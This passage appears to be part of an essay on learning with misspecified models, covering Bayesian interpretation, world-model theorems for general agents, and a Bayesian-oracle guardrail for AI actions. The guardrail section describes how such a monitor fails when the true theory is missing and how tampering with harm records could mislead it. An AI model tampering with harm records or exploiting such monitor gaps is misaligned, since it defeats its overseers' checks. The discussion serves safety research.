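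The estimate of β fails because, for any value of β, some curve δ exactly makes up the difference between the model and the true process. Even with unlimited data, the learner can identify only the sum of the model's prediction and δ, and the prior determines how the learner divides that sum. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after adding realistic knowledge about friction. They required δ and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5.

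O'Hagan's other example shows that more data can improve a model's forecasts while making its parameter estimates worse. An object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools. Its temperature peaks at 12.2, at time 2.2. After 91 observations up to time 1, a slightly wrong model puts the peak at 19.4, at time 5.0. With observations up to time 4, it puts the peak at 11.9, which is nearly right, but its estimate of the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, worsens from 10.6 to 12.8.

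Econometricians call the parameters of the closest model pseudo-true. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2024) quotes Hansen and Lee's remark that such values are hard to interpret economically, which limits interest in methods for estimating them.

### What a probability means when every hypothesis is false

If the learner knows that every line is wrong, it is unclear what a posterior over lines expresses. By the axioms of probability, a hypothesis that someone knows to be false has probability zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise it, but scientists routinely give such hypotheses positive probabilities. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe the models in use in their field as "not merely falsifiable, but actually false". They treat a posterior as a consequence of the model's assumptions, not as a degree of belief that the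 model is true. They argue that an analyst should test those assumptions against the data and change the model if they fail.

Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, keeps Bayes' rule and interprets the learner's forecasts as guesses about the next observation. If the order of the observations is irrelevant to these guesses, de Finetti's theorem shows that they have the form of a prior updated by Bayes' rule. De Blasi, in *Discussion on article "Bayesian inference with misspecified models" by Stephen G. Walker*, notes that this interpretation requires fewer assumptions about how the data arise.

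Walker also suggests that the prior should express beliefs about which hypothesis is closest to the truth. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, objects that Bayes' rule then combines a prior over one set of statements with likelihoods for another. For the coin learner, the prior would apply to "3/4 is the closest hypothesis", while the likelihoods would come from "heads has a chance of 3/4", which gives every sequence of flips a probability. The first statement doesn't determine those probabilities, because it is true whenever the chance of heads is above 1/2.

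Vassend's own solution is to keep the hypotheses unchanged and reinterpret the probability of each as the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. Closeness depends on the user's goal. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* gives the example of fitting a straight line to the relation between air pressure and wind speed in storms, when the true relation is a gently sloping curve. Someone designing a building to withstand strong winds wants the largest error to be small and should rule out very steep lines. Someone who only wants the line to be exactly right at some pressure should favour steep lines, because they are more likely to cross the curve.

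Vassend's argument concerns priors, and the interpretation is harder to defend for posteriors. Suppose the coin learner knows that the true chance of heads is either 0.49 or 0.51, with equal probability. Once it has seen ten more heads than tails, its posterior odds for the 3/4 hypothesis over the 1/4 hypothesis are about 59,000 to one. But the odds that 3/4 is closer to the true chance are (0.51/0.49)¹⁰, or about 1.5 to one.

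Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, avoids this difficulty by treating every probability in a Bayesian model as the degree of belief someone would have on the supposition that one of the model's hypotheses is true. On that supposition, 59,000 to one is correct. Vassend argues that a version of this reading is equivalent to the one based on closeness. Niiniluoto (2021) thinks the idea is basically right but that the technical details need correction. The coin example suggests that the two readings can give the same prior but different posteriors.

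Neither reading makes it safe to bet on the posterior. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the coin learner becomes certain of the 3/4 hypothesis, which is the closer one. If it then pays 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, it loses 15 cents per flip on average. Sprenger accepts that a posterior doesn't commit anyone to bets. He compares a Bayesian model to a formula for a cannonball's path that ignores air resistance, so that an engineer has to correct the result by judgement. This is a sensible account of scientific practice, but the theory doesn't cover the correction, which matters most for decisions.

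### Adding hypotheses later

Some philosophers want to let the learner add hypotheses to its class as it goes. In the open-minded Bayesianism of Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016), the learner reserves some prior weight for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the learner gives it part of this weight and calculates its posterior as if it had been in the class from the beginning.

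Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide (2021) showed that adding hypotheses during learning can prevent convergence even when the class contains the truth, because people can design the new hypotheses to fit past data. For example, suppose a coin is fair and the class includes the fair-coin hypothesis. After 20 flips, someone proposes that the observed sequence was certain and that all later flips will be heads. This hypothesis gives the observed flips about a million times the probability that the fair-coin hypothesis does. If the fair-coin hypothesis has most of the weight and the new one starts with a thousandth, the odds become about 1,000 to one in favour of the new one. The next tail refutes it, but someone can then propose another like it.

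Their remedy is to judge a new hypothesis only on data that arrive after it is proposed, much as online learners treat a specialist that has made no predictions until now. The total weight given to new hypotheses must also be limited. If the first receives 1/4 of all the weight, the next 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the older hypotheses together lose at most half of their weight, which adds at most 0.693 nats to the regret. The learner can then converge to the truth once the true hypothesis has been proposed. A learner much smaller than its world may never receive that hypothesis, and until it does, only the regret guarantee applies.

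Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020) goes further and drops the requirement that beliefs change only by conditioning on evidence. The idea comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose standard example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The glimpse might raise someone's probability that the cloth is green to 70% without making them certain of any statement they could condition on. A radical probabilist can also change beliefs by thinking, so Dawid's weather forecaster could respond to a record of miscalibration. Beliefs are still constrained. For example, someone who is sure they will believe something to degree 70% tomorrow should normally believe it to that degree today. Logical induction gives a mathematical version of this view, with guarantees that are relative to a class of traders. Giving up a fixed set of hypotheses removes the need for one of them to be true,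 but it does not by itself ensure that beliefs track the truth.

### Whether competence requires a true model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove a theorem that seems to favour the stricter standard. Their agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as going to a machine and then carrying out a series of repairs. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that someone who sees only the agent's choices can work out the probability P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

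√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent pairs of alternatives. Suppose that an action leads to a certain state 60% of the time. The agent can choose to make this happen at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times, and its first move shows which it chose. A perfect agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 59 and "at most k" from 60 on, so the point where it switches reveals the 60%.

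With δ = 0.2 and P = 1/2, the error is at most 0.08 for n = 101 and 0.008 for n = 10,001. But for an event with probability 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is 0.005, five times the probability itself, so a competent agent can still be badly wrong about rare disasters. The theorem also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next state need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

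Their experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals, so the result does not seem to require the agent to be competent at every goal.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it observes the state fully. This last assumption rules out the hidden quantities that make truth-tracking controversial. An agent can also achieve every goal without knowing which of two variables influences the other if they change at the same moment, because the transition probabilities are usually compatible with both directions.

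Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random and see the state only partly, provided that δ is below 1/2. The goals in the extension still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, no knowledge of the states could help such an agent.

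By the theorem, an agent that succeeds at many long tasks must have accurate information about how the observable world responds to its actions. Matching the best hypothesis in a poor class is not enough for that. But the theorem doesn't show that a limited agent can get this information. It implies that an agent too small for an accurate model cannot be competent at all these tasks. Richens and colleagues conclude that such general competence is possible only in domains where learning a model is feasible. An agent with a narrower set of tasks can still do well with a model that is wrong about everything irrelevant to them.

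### Bounding harm without the true theory

The choice of standard matters most when a single mistake could be serious. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability that the action causes harm may be too high. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail uses the estimate from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

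To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by posterior probability. A theory counts if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories, except with a chance of failure that the user chooses, if

α < (chance of failure) × (prior weight of the true theory)

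The data need not be independent. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and the user accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.00005, so the guardrail has to include very improbable theories. It has to include more of them as the true theory's prior weight shrinks, and if that weight is zero, no positive α is small enough.

Caution reduces an agent's reward even when the hypothesis class contains the truth. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten actions. An episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a limit. The true theory was one of 1,024 in the class. When α was near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. The guardrail blocked few actions when α was near one, and explosions were frequent.

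Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior still concentrates on the closest theories. But the harm bound no longer holds. The normal model described earlier, for example, assumes too small a variance. Suppose harm means a reading more than 4 units from the mean. Once the data have determined the mean, the probability of harm is one in 16,000 under even the most pessimistic plausible theory, while the true probability is one in 22. A guardrail with a threshold of 1% would therefore approve the action.

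A calibration check would soon expose this error. That is good enough for harms that are frequent, visible and small, but the check would come too late for a harm that can happen only once.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an error that checking past forecasts would not reveal in time. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are right, the theories make the same forecasts and the data never change the odds between them. If the recording fails, the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. Their guardrail can respond by keeping both theories on its list and treating tampering with the records as a harm, but only if the hypothesis class contains the right theory.

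They list deriving such bounds from partial theories as an open problem. Solving it might remove the need for a prior that gives weight to a complete and correct model. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are an obvious candidate for these partial theories. A hypothesis could consist only of the claim that a certain action causes harm at most 1% of the time. The claim would still have to be true, but a true claim about one action is much easier to find than a complete and correct model.

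### Evidence that would favour each standard

The dispute concerns models that forecast almost equally well, so more data of the same kind cannot settle it. A better test would be to train learners until their log losses are equal, change the conditions (for example, by removing the friction from the simple machine), and compare how well they act. Low regret would be enough in practice if learners with false latent variables usually did about as well as those with true ones. If the learners with false variables often failed, users would need to know more about a model than how well it has forecast.

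Whether matching the best hypothesis is enough probably depends on what the model is used for, as it did for Wang and colleagues' grid-world agents. Low regret is enough for a forecaster whose conditions stay the same, but not for someone who plans to intervene or who cares about something that nobody measures.

Truth-tracking is also a more reasonable demand when a learner can estimate one quantity correctly without a true model of everything else. For example, a normal model can estimate the mean correctly even when the data are not normally distributed. Similarly, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found the machine's efficiency without knowing the formula for friction, because they knew that friction vanishes at low effort. In both cases the learner needed a true assumption about how the quantity relates to the data, and it could not have obtained that assumption by achieving low regret.
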